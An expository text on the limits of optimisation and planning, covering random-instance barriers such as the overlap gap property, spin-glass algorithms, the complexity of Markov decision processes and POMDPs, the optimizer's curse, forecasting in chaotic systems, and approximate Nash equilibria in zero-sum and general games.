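Proven bounds on the number of exchanges can still be far above the number observed. For random maps, an earlier analysis bounded the expected number at about $n^{10}\log n$, which is more than $10^{30}$ for a thousand stops. Johnson and McGeoch counted fewer than 200 when starting from greedy tours. Smoothed analysis also helps less with logical formulas, because a clause can't be changed slightly.

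### Instances that still defeat solvers

Johnson and McGeoch call routing something of an outlier among NP-hard problems, because most others lack a heuristic as fast and effective as Lin–Kernighan.

Even tours are harder to optimise when the distances don't come from a map. Johnson and McGeoch also tested tables of independent random distances. With 31,623 stops, 2-opt ended 150% above the bound, 3-opt 80% and Lin–Kernighan 6.9%, and all three gaps were still growing with the number of stops. Unusual maps are also harder. On one instance with 3,795 tightly clustered stops, Lin–Kernighan ended more than 8% above the bound. Considering neighbours in every direction, not just the nearest ones, reduced this to 3.9%.

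In the quadratic assignment problem, a planner assigns facilities to sites so that those exchanging the most goods are close together. The transport cost of each placement depends on all the others, and the usual relaxations give weak bounds. Researchers solved a well-known instance with 30 facilities in 2000, but the computation took the equivalent of about seven years on one workstation, while a travelling salesman problem with 30 stops is trivial by comparison.

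Clause-learning solvers fail on some formulas that people find easy. Anyone can see that 30 pigeons do not fit into 29 holes with one pigeon per hole. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that if you show this by combining clauses, as basic clause-learning solvers do, the length of the proof grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A solver that can reason by counting avoids the problem, so a better way of reasoning can help more than a faster solver.

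### Half of the maximum

Random instances often lack structure that solvers can use. Suppose an organiser wants to invite as many people as possible from a network of $n$ people, but no two guests may know each other. Such a group is called an independent set. Each pair knows each other with probability $d/n$, so each person has about $d$ acquaintances on average.

A simple method goes down the list and invites everyone who knows none of the guests so far. After $s$ invitations, the next person qualifies with probability of about $e^{-ds/n}$, so invitations become rarer as the party grows. The final number of guests is about

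$$\frac{n}{d}\ln(1+d).$$

In a sparse random graph with $n$ vertices and average degree $d$, the largest independent set (a set of vertices with no edges between them) has about $2(n/d)\ln d$ vertices when $d$ is large. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (Gamarnik, 2025) reports that no known efficient algorithm finds an independent set larger than about half that size.

The ratio approaches one half slowly. For a million people with 100 acquaintances each, the simple method gives a guest list of about 46,000. The maximum is near 68,000 by Alan Frieze's more precise formula, so the method reaches about two thirds of it.

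In a dense random network of $n$ people, where each pair are friends with probability 1/2, the largest group of mutual friends has about $2\log_2 n$ members when $n$ is very large. In 1976 Richard Karp described a simple algorithm that finds a group half that size and challenged others to do better, but nobody had by January 2025. The inapproximability theorems do not explain this, because they concern the worst networks, where guaranteeing even a tiny fraction of the maximum is NP-hard.

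The gap can be even wider for random formulas. If each clause contains $K$ randomly chosen literals, satisfying assignments almost certainly exist up to about $2^K \ln 2$ clauses per variable. The best algorithms with proven guarantees find them only up to a ratio proportional to $2^K (\ln K)/K$. For $K=20$, these leading terms suggest that the algorithms reach only about a fifth of the ratio at which solutions still exist.

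### The overlap gap property

David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan traced this barrier to the distances between good solutions. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two solutions above a certain quality are either very similar or very different. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) calls this gap a fundamental discontinuity in the set of distances.

A count of pairs of parties shows how such a gap arises. Measure their sizes in units of $(n/d)\ln d$, so that the simple method reaches 1 and the maximum is 2. Take two parties of size $x$ that have $y$ guests in common. For large $d$, the expected number of such pairs in the network is roughly $e^{cE}$, where $c = n(\ln d)^2/d$ and

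$$E = (2x - y) - \left(x^2 - \frac{y^2}{2}\right).$$

The first bracket reflects how many ways there are to choose the guests, and the second how unlikely it is that the guests at each party are all strangers to one another. For $x=1.8$, $E$ is 0.36 if the parties share no guests and 0.18 if they are identical. At $y=1$ it is −0.14, so a large network almost certainly contains no two parties of this size that share that many guests. Some range of overlaps is ruled out in this way for every $x$ above $1+1/\sqrt2$, which is about 85% of the maximum.

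The gap blocks any algorithm that is stable, meaning that a small change in the network changes its answer only slightly. The argument has four steps:

1. Start with one random network and redraw the pairs one at a time until the network is completely new.
2. Run the algorithm on each network along the way. Because it is stable, its answer changes only a little each time.
3. Compare each answer with the first one. They begin identical, but the last answer must differ greatly from the first if both are good, because good solutions to unrelated networks have little in common.
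4. The overlap therefore passes through the forbidden range at some point. The same gap applies to good solutions from different networks in the sequence, so at least one of the answers was not good.

Comparing two solutions at a time proves that stable algorithms can't get beyond 85% of the optimum. Later proofs compared many solutions at once and lowered this limit to one half when $d$ is large, which matches what the known algorithms achieve. Many algorithms are stable, including those that decide about each person by looking only at a small neighbourhood. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) uses overlap gaps to prove limits on low-degree polynomials, shallow circuits and a physical process called Langevin dynamics.

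Some efficient algorithms are not stable. Gaussian elimination, for example, uses algebra to solve random systems of parity equations quickly, even though these systems can have an overlap gap. An efficient algorithm might likewise overcome the barrier for independent sets if someone found a hidden structure to exploit. Gamarnik thinks it quite possible that the limits apply to all polynomial-time algorithms, but proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP.

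### Spin glasses

Some random problems with an equally complicated set of solutions are easy. Suppose every pair of pupils has a random score, positive if they work well together and negative if they do not. A school divides the pupils into two classes, adding the score of each pair it keeps together and subtracting the score of each pair it separates. Physicists call this the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a spin glass, a disordered magnetic material.

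If the scores follow a bell curve with variance $1/n$, the best total is about $0.763n$. A standard method based on eigenvectors reaches $0.637n$, or 83% of that, and the simplest semidefinite relaxation does no better on large instances. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum for arbitrary scores.

Montanari's *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (2018) gives an algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum on nearly all large random instances, in time proportional to $n^2$. The algorithm starts with every pupil halfway between the two classes and moves them all in small steps. Each step improves the total and is at right angles to the earlier steps. The process continues until nearly every pupil has reached one class or the other.

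The method works because the good solutions form a tree whose branches divide at every level, without gaps, so a series of small steps can follow a branch to a near-optimal solution. Montanari had to assume that the tree has no gaps. Two papers from 2026, one by H.-B. Chen and one by OpenAI, offer proofs of a version of this property that describes the optimum directly.

Montanari's theorem did not specify how quickly the work grows as the error shrinks. Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model*, reduced the work to the order of $n^2/\varepsilon$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, so halving the error only doubles the work. The guarantee holds only when $n is large enough, and cutting the error from 1% to 0.5% raises the required $n$ about fivefold. Herman and colleagues still assume that the tree has no gaps,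 rather than relying on the two new papers. Their estimate also excludes the work of computing in advance certain functions that are the same for every instance. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two of the main ideas, including using each slow matrix multiplication for several small steps.

Practical programs also come close to the optimum. *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ∼0.76 SK-model ground state free energy* (2025) reports reaching about 0.76, when the optimum is 0.763. According to a paper in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, QAOA, a quantum algorithm, attains the optimum in the limit of large instances and long circuits, but Herman and colleagues point out that the paper gives no rate at which the error shrinks.

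Montanari's result also covers Max-Cut on dense random networks, where a percentage of the optimum can be misleading. If half of all pairs among 10,000 pupils quarrel, dividing the pupils into two groups by coin toss separates about 12.5 million of the 25 million quarrelling pairs. The best division separates about 12.7 million, so the random division is within 2% of the optimum. Montanari therefore measures success by the gain over a random division, and the algorithm achieves nearly all of the largest possible gain.

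The barrier returns if the random scores in the spin-glass problem belong to groups of four pupils instead of pairs. The tree of good solutions then has gaps, and the best known algorithms stop at a value strictly below the optimum. Brice Huang and Mark Sellke proved that no stable algorithm can exceed that value.

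## How hard is it to find a near-best plan when the future is uncertain?

A dispatcher can plan a whole delivery tour in advance because the addresses don't change. Many other plans run into events that nobody can foresee, so the planner needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation that may arise. Finding the best policy can be much harder than finding the best tour. Poor information can also limit a planner, who may then gain more from measuring than from searching for a better plan.

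### When the planner can see the state

A Markov decision process models a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. It has a set of states and a set of actions, and the current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state.

Suppose a pump is either good or worn. A good pump earns 100 a day and has a 20% chance of wearing out overnight. A worn pump earns 40 a day and stays worn. Servicing it takes a day, earns nothing and makes it good again. The operator can find the best policy by starting from the last day and working backwards:

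| Days left | Good pump, run it | Worn pump, run it | Worn pump, service it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 188 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 270 | 140 | 188 |

Each entry is the day's earnings plus the average value of the best choices on later days. With two days left, for example, a good pump is worth 100 plus 80% of 100 plus 20% of 40, or 188. The best policy is to service a worn pump on any day except the last.

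With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 days, this method takes about a billion steps, or one second on the computer from the earlier examples. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, note that polynomial-time methods also exist for problems with no last day. They also prove that these problems are among the hardest in P, so using many processors probably doesn't solve them much faster.

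Here "polynomial" means polynomial in the number of states. A plant with 300 pumps that affect one another has $2^{300}$ states, or about $10^{90}$, but a few pages may be enough to describe it. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) proved in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that for problems described this compactly, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a fixed amount of the best expected reward. This result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption.

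### When the state is hidden

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the planner sees only clues to the state. Suppose the pump is underground and its earnings arrive at the end of the season, so the operator relies on a gauge to judge its condition. The gauge shows the true condition half the time and a random condition otherwise, so it is right three times out of four. The best action can now depend on every reading so far, and there are about a billion possible sequences of readings over 30 days.

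The operator can summarise a history as a belief, which is a probability for each state. With two states the belief is a single number and the problem is manageable, but with many states the number of beliefs a planner has to consider can grow exponentially.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning a fixed number of steps with a hidden state is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP. A tour is short enough to write down and check, but the best policy for a POMDP may have no short description. Requiring a short policy makes the problem somewhat easier, according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, but it remains NP-hard, and even calculating the expected reward of one such policy is hard.

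Settling for an approximation doesn't help in the worst case. Lusena and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best expected reward, unless P = PSPACE. One of their simpler proofs, for a planner who gets no observations at all, shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns a 3SAT formula into a planning problem. With 100 clauses, the problem works like this:

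1. Chance picks one of the clauses but doesn't reveal which.
2. The planner sets each variable to true or false.
3. If the chosen clause holds, the next round begins. If it fails, the planner is stuck for ever.
4. The planner earns a reward only by surviving 10,000 rounds.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the planner can repeat it every round and always succeed. If none does, each round has at least a 1% chance of failure, so the chance of succeeding in every round is at most $0.99^{10000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. An algorithm that guaranteed even a thousandth of the best expected reward could therefore be used to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

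When planning has no time limit, the problem can be impossible for any computer to solve. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm, however long it runs, can always determine whether some policy meets a given target. A similar result holds even for a process with seven states and five actions.

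Approximation does help here if later rewards count for less. If each day's reward counts 10% less than the previous day's, everything after the first 44 days makes up less than 1% of the largest possible total, so the planner can ignore those days and solve a finite problem. Madani and colleagues showed that without such discounting, approximation is undecidable too. Chatterjee and Chmelík, in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, describe an extreme version in which either some policy almost always succeeds or every policy almost always fails, and no algorithm can always tell which.

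### Several agents

Planning becomes harder still when several agents work towards the same goal but each sees something different. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this problem is NEXP-complete even with two agents and fewer steps than states. NEXP is like NP, except that checking the evidence for a "yes" may take exponential time. Because P ≠ NEXP has been proved, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem.

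In the proof, two agents who cannot communicate each learn the address of one square on a huge board and must name a tile for it. Rules limit which tiles can be neighbours. An address of 100 bits is enough for a board with $2^{50}$ squares on each side. The agents can be sure of giving compatible answers only if they agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the entire board.

*The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) shows that approximation doesn't lower such bounds, but communication does. According to *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, the problem drops to PSPACE-complete if the agents can exchange messages freely, because they can pool their observations and act as one. Copies of an AI that share everything they observe would therefore avoid this extra difficulty, but people who can't keep each other informed would still face it.

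| Problem | Best policy | Near-best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Visible state, every state listed | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Visible state, compact description | Provably not polynomial | Provably not polynomial |
| Hidden state, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | No fixed fraction unless P = PSPACE |
| Hidden state, no last step, discounting | Undecidable | Computable, but slow |
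| Hidden state, no last step, no discounting | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Several agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | Still NEXP-hard |

### Informative observations

These are worst-case results, and Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms come close to the optimum on many instances. The planner in the 10,000-round problem learned nothing along the way. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) studied the case where every observation carries some information.

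Their condition requires people with different beliefs about the state to expect different observations. Suppose one operator thinks the pump is worn with probability 90% and another thinks the probability is 10%. The first expects the gauge to show "worn" with probability 70%, and the second with probability 30%, so a difference of 80 percentage points in belief becomes 40 points in the expected reading. The ratio of the second difference to the first is one half here, and the condition requires it to stay above some fixed number $\gamma$ for every pair of different beliefs.

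Early mistakes then fade. The operator might start out 1,000 to 1 sure that the pump is good when it is worn. Each reading of "worn" triples the odds that it is worn, and each reading of "good" divides them by three. After 18 right readings and 6 wrong ones, the odds are about 531 to 1 that it is worn. Golowich and colleagues proved that errors in belief shrink exponentially on average, even if the state keeps changing. A near-optimal policy therefore needs only a limited number of recent observations and actions.

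This gives an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a size of 1,000, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ steps, compared with $10^{301}$ for $2^n$. The guarantee is not yet useful in practice. For a gauge like the operator's, the proof ensures only that a measure of the error shrinks by a factor of $1-2^{-44}$ per step, although real errors can fade much faster. The condition also requires at least as many possible observations as states, which may not hold in a complicated world. Golowich and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, which is widely believed but unproven.

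### The optimizer's curse

A planner with unlimited computing power still has to estimate how well each plan would work. If it picks the plan with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one that it has overestimated. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The effect occurs even if the estimates are right on average. For example, if three plans are all worth zero and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

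Suppose the true values of 1,000 plans follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in estimating them follow the same distribution, independently of the values. The highest estimate then averages about 4.6. Because values and errors vary equally, about half of this is error, so the plan with that estimate is worth about 2.3 on average, while the best of the 1,000 plans is worth about 3.2.

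Searching a million plans raises the value of the chosen one to only about 3.4, while the best of them is worth about 4.9. A planner using the noisy estimates would have to search about 250,000 plans to get the 3.2 that a planner with perfect evaluations would get from the original 1,000.

In general, if the errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the chosen plan is worth on average

$$\frac{M_n}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}},$$

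where $M_n$ is the average value of the best of $n$ plans. The table compares two ways of improving on a search of 1,000 plans.

| Size of errors, $\sigma$ | 1,000 plans | A million plans | 1,000 plans, errors halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.23 | 4.84 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 3.44 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

When the estimates are already accurate, searching more plans improves the choice a lot, and better information barely improves it. When the errors are three times as large as the differences between plans, halving the errors helps more than searching a thousand times as many plans.

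A planner with a limited number of tests also has to choose between testing more plans and testing each one more accurately. If every test of a plan has an independent error, halving the error takes four tests per plan. With $\sigma = 1$ and 4,000 tests in total, testing 1,000 plans four times each gives a plan worth 2.90, while testing 4,000 plans once each gives one worth 2.56. With $\sigma = 0.1$, testing 4,000 plans once is better, at 3.60 against 3.24. A planner can often do better than either by testing every plan once and retesting only the most promising.

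Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what the planner would have expected without that estimate. In the example, this halves every estimate, so the planner correctly expects 2.3 instead of 4.6. The planner still chooses the same plan, because halving all the estimates doesn't change their order.

The adjustment can change the choice if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose an exotic plan has an estimate of 4 with an error of 2, and a familiar plan has an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5. With true values distributed as before, the adjusted estimates are 0.8 and 1.6, so the familiar plan is better.

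The curse is weaker when the plans differ a lot in true value, because errors are then less likely to change which plan looks best. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007. The curse can also be much worse than in the example. If very large errors are more common than very large true values, then beyond some point extra search mostly finds plans with bigger errors, and the chosen plan gets worse.

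### Forecasts in chaotic systems

Better information also has limits. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially until they are as large as the differences between unrelated cases. One simple chaotic system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drops any whole part. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. If a forecaster measures the starting value as 0.101, the forecast after eight steps is 0.856 when the true value is 0.6, because the error of 0.001 has doubled eight times to 0.256. Halving the initial error to 0.0005 delays an error of this size by one step.

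In general, if errors double every $T$ days, an initial error $e$ reaches the largest tolerable error $E$ after

$$t = T \log_2 (E/e)$$

days. Halving $e$ always adds exactly $T$ days, however good the measurements already are. Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 4 degrees. An initial error of half a degree gives six days of useful forecasts. Reducing it a thousandfold adds only 20 more. If halving the error takes four times as many measurements, those 20 days cost about a million times as many. Real weather may be less forgiving, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large ones.

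Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, discusses the argument that such limits on prediction leave a superhuman intelligence with little advantage over people, since human societies may be as hard to forecast as the weather. Sotala replies that the existence of a limit doesn't show that people are close to it. Forecasts also suffer from wrong models and too little computing time, and a more capable planner could reduce both problems without new measurements.

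The limit also applies only to details that depend on the exact starting point. Nobody can forecast the temperature on a particular day next July, but anyone in Europe can plan on July being warmer than January. A plan that relies only on predictable facts like this can extend far beyond the forecast horizon.

### Replanning

A planner that gets feedback doesn't need an accurate forecast of the whole future. It can make a rough long plan, carry out the first part, observe the result and plan again. If errors double every two days and the planner measures and corrects every day, they grow by only about 41% between corrections, however long the plan is.

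Feedback would also remove most of the difficulty from the 10,000-round problem. Suppose the planner has an assignment that satisfies 99 of the 100 clauses. If one failure is final, the planner has almost no chance of finishing. If it can see each failure and repeat the round, it finishes after about 10,100 rounds on average, only 1% more than with a perfect assignment.

Replanning is less useful when feedback is late or uninformative. If errors double every two days and results take 20 days to arrive, errors grow about a thousandfold before the planner can respond. Feedback also affects how well planners learn. Sotala cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found that experience produces real skill in weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters, but much less in intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon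 learn whether they were right.

A planner that replans can also fail to look for the information it needs. One common shortcut for POMDPs that Lusena and colleagues list is to act as if the most likely state were certain. An operator who does this would never pay to inspect the pump, because the inspection would seem worthless. A better policy considers how much a test could improve later decisions.

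Some early choices also can't be undone. A company that builds a factory in the wrong place can replan its deliveries every morning, but the factory stays where it is. For such commitments, the original plan has to be good enough without later corrections, as does any plan that must work on the first attempt. Opponents who adapt create a further problem, because they can change their own plans between corrections.

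## How close to equilibrium must a player be to be hard to beat?

A strategy that beats one opponent easily may lose badly to another, so game theorists also judge a strategy by how much it would lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player close to equilibrium can lose only a little to any opponent. A player far from equilibrium can still beat every opponent who hasn't found its weakness, as some game-playing programs have done for years.

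### Rock-paper-scissors

If a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a player who chooses among the three options at random with equal probability averages 0 against any opponent. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property is a Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each.

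| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 40% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

The best reply is to play paper every time, which wins an average of 0.1 points per round. Mixing in other options can't improve on that. The strategy's exploitability is therefore 0.1 points per round. Exploitability is how much worse a strategy does than equilibrium play when each faces the opponent best suited to beat it. Over 1,000 rounds, the strategy's expected loss is at most 100 points, even against an opponent who knows the percentages.

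In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing alone. This limits losses in every two-player zero-sum game, where the two scores always add up to zero. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each such game has a value $v$, an average score that the first player can secure and that the second player can prevent the first from exceeding. If two strategies form an approximate equilibrium, the limit follows in three steps:

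1. The first player's best reply to the second player's strategy earns at least $v$. The first player is within $\varepsilon$ of that reply, and so earns at least $v-\varepsilon$.
2. The second player can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by changing, so a change costs the first player at most another $\varepsilon$.
3. The first player's strategy therefore earns at least $v-2\varepsilon$ against every opponent.

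The limit is relative to the value of the game, which may be a loss. For example, a chess player who starts without a queen can defend perfectly and still lose.

### More players and shared interests

This protection fails with three players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails at the same time. If one differs from the other two, that person pays each of them 1. If all three match, nobody pays. When all three toss fair coins, each averages 0 and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

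If two of the three players secretly agree on a random side each round, the third differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average. The third player can't predict the side, so no strategy helps. The equilibrium protects each player only against one opponent changing strategy at a time.

Players with shared interests can also do badly when each plays an exact equilibrium strategy, because their strategies may belong to different equilibria. Two drivers approaching each other are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and each of these is an equilibrium, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

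### Solving zero-sum games

Linear programming finds an equilibrium strategy for a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time. For rock-paper-scissors, let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the chances of playing each option. The program maximizes the guaranteed score $v$ under these constraints:

$$p-s\ge v,\qquad s-r\ge v,\qquad r-p\ge v,\qquad r+p+s=1.$$

The first three inequalities give the average score against an opponent who always plays rock, paper and scissors respectively. Adding them gives $0\ge 3v$, so no strategy guarantees more than 0. Only $r=p=s=1/3$ guarantees 0.

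The work is polynomial in the size of the full game, and that size can be enormous. For large games, programmers usually prefer regret minimization, which improves a strategy through repeated play against itself. A simple version called regret matching works like this:

1. After each round, calculate how much more each option would have earned than the option actually played. Add this to a running total for that option, called its regret.
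2. In the next round, choose options with positive regret in proportion to their regrets. If there are none, choose at random.
3. At the end, use the average of all the strategies played along the way.

Suppose a player opens with rock against paper and loses 1. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so their regrets are 1 and 2. The player next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player then plays scissors against rock, the total regrets become 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

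In a two-player zero-sum game, regret matching may keep changing each player's strategy from round to round, but the average strategies approach equilibrium. Their combined exploitability is at most the sum of the players' average regrets. Average regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so by this bound, ten times the accuracy takes 100 times as many rounds. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues extended the method to games with hidden cards by keeping separate regrets at every decision point, a technique they called counterfactual regret minimization. Most strong poker programs since then have used some version of it.

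### Why other games are harder

John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou point out in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that his proof is not constructive, so it left open whether any fast method could find an equilibrium.

The standard evidence that none exists starts from a problem called End-of-a-Line. In one example, arrows join $2^{100}$ points into lines and loops, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. Two small circuits calculate the next and previous point for any point. One end of one line is known, and the task is to find any other end. Another end must exist, because every line has two, but following the line could take about $2^{100}$ steps.

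PPAD is the class of problems that translate into End-of-a-Line in polynomial time. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that this holds even for two players, in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). They also proved that, unless PPAD is contained in P, no method can find an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$.

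PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. The usual proofs of NP-hardness don't apply to finding an equilibrium, because they need a question whose answer can be "no", and an equilibrium always exists. These results also have little bearing on how hard a player is to beat, because they concern games with shared interests or more than two players, where playing an equilibrium strategy would not limit a player's losses.

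### Approximate equilibria in general games

Scale every payoff to lie between 0 and 1. A very short algorithm by Constantinos Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Christos Papadimitriou then finds an approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 1/2$ in any two-player game:

1. Give the first player any option, $x$.
2. Give the second player a best reply to $x$, called $y$.
3. Find the first player's best reply to $y$, called $z$, and have the first player toss a coin between $x$ and $z$.

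When the coin picks $x$, the second player is already playing a best reply, and the first could gain at most 1 by switching. When it picks $z$, the roles are reversed. Each player can therefore gain at most 1/2 on average by switching.

Later algorithms lowered this to 0.3393, where it stayed for fifteen years. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) then achieved any value above 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095, the record since October 2026. OpenAI's Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof. Even at this value, a player might gain about 31% of the payoff range by changing strategy, which is far from equilibrium in practice.

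For smaller errors, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a slower method based on sampling. Take any exact equilibrium and draw $k$ options at random from each player's strategy. If $k$ is large enough, every option earns nearly the same against the sample as against the full strategy. The sampled options were all best replies in the original equilibrium, so they are still nearly best replies. A standard bound on sampling errors shows that with $n$ options per player,

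$$k > \frac{2\ln(4n)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough. An algorithm can therefore try every pair of samples of this size until it finds one that works, without knowing the equilibrium in advance. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, gives the running time as $n^{O((\log n)/\varepsilon^2)}$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ this is quasi-polynomial.

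The method is useless for games of ordinary size. When each player has 1,000 options and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula requires samples of 1,659 draws, and there are about $10^{762}$ possible samples for each player. An exact equilibrium can be found in only about $10^{602}$ attempts by guessing which options each player uses and solving a linear program for each guess.

Guarantees are weaker with more players. For three players, the best known guarantee is an error just above 1/2, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). As the number of players grows, the error in known guarantees approaches 1, a bound that any strategies satisfy.

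### Rubinstein's hypothesis

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that the sampling method is close to the best possible for some fixed $\varepsilon$ if "ETH for PPAD" is true. This hypothesis is that End-of-a-Line takes $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ steps, where $n$ is the size of the two circuits. The tilde means that the exponent may be as small as $n$ divided by a fixed power of $\log n$.

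The proof turns End-of-a-Line into a two-player game with roughly $N = 2^{\sqrt n}$ options for each player, so $2^n$ equals $N^{\log_2 N}$, ignoring smaller factors. For $n=400$, each player has about a million options, and $2^{400}$ is about a million to the 20th power. An algorithm that found approximate equilibria in much less than $N^{\log_2 N}$ time would solve End-of-a-Line faster than the hypothesis allows.

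Rubinstein's hypothesis is different from the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 3SAT, which was refuted in October 2026. A circuit translates into a 3SAT formula of proportional size, so the new 3SAT algorithms also speed up End-of-a-Line slightly. A version of Rubinstein's hypothesis that required $2^{cn}$ steps for circuits with $n$ gates would also have been refuted. But the new algorithms divide the exponent by less than $\sqrt{\log n}$, and Deng and colleagues note that the original hypothesis is already consistent with savings of this kind.

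Rubinstein's theorem would still hold if the saving were somewhat larger. As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) presents the theorem, a substantially faster method for approximate equilibria would reduce the exponent for End-of-a-Line from $n$ to a smaller power, such as $n^{0.99}$. Brunner and colleagues point out that the October algorithms don't save that much even on 3SAT.

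The refutation weakened one reason for believing the hypothesis, its similarity to the one for 3SAT. Rubinstein also relied on proofs that End-of-a-Line is hard for algorithms that only run the circuits, without using their internal structure. Those proofs still hold, but they don't rule out methods that exploit that structure, as the October algorithms exploit the structure of formulas.

A second 2026 result strengthened the theory without replacing the hypothesis. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, conjectured a version of the PCP theorem for PPAD, which says that in games with many players it is hard even to find strategies under which all but a small fraction of players have little to gain by changing. The *OpenAI Math Collection* contains a proof of this conjecture with a quasilinear translation, which enlarges the problem by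 only logarithmic factors. This matters because a translation that squared the problem's size would weaken a bound of $2^n$ to $2^{\sqrt n}$.

The new theorem hardly changes the status of Rubinstein's theorem, which did not rely on this conjecture. Rubinstein's theorem still depends on ETH for PPAD, because a translation shows that one problem is as hard as another but not how long either takes. The new theorem does remove one of the two assumptions in Golowich's result, which covers errors that shrink as the game grows. If ETH for PPAD is true, the exponent $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ is close to the best possible for these shrinking errors too, so halving the error roughly quadruples the exponent.

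Such a theorem can allow only a limited number of failures. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) studies networks of arithmetic and logic gates whose values must be consistent, a standard starting point for PPAD proofs. If a solution may violate more than a fifth of the gates, a polynomial-time algorithm can find one.

Again assuming ETH for PPAD, Deng and colleagues proved that even very rough approximation is hard with enough players. For every fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can find an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium.

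### Poker

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, so low exploitability protects a player against every opponent. Results below are in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. The other forced bet is half as large, and the players take turns posting each, so a player who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand.

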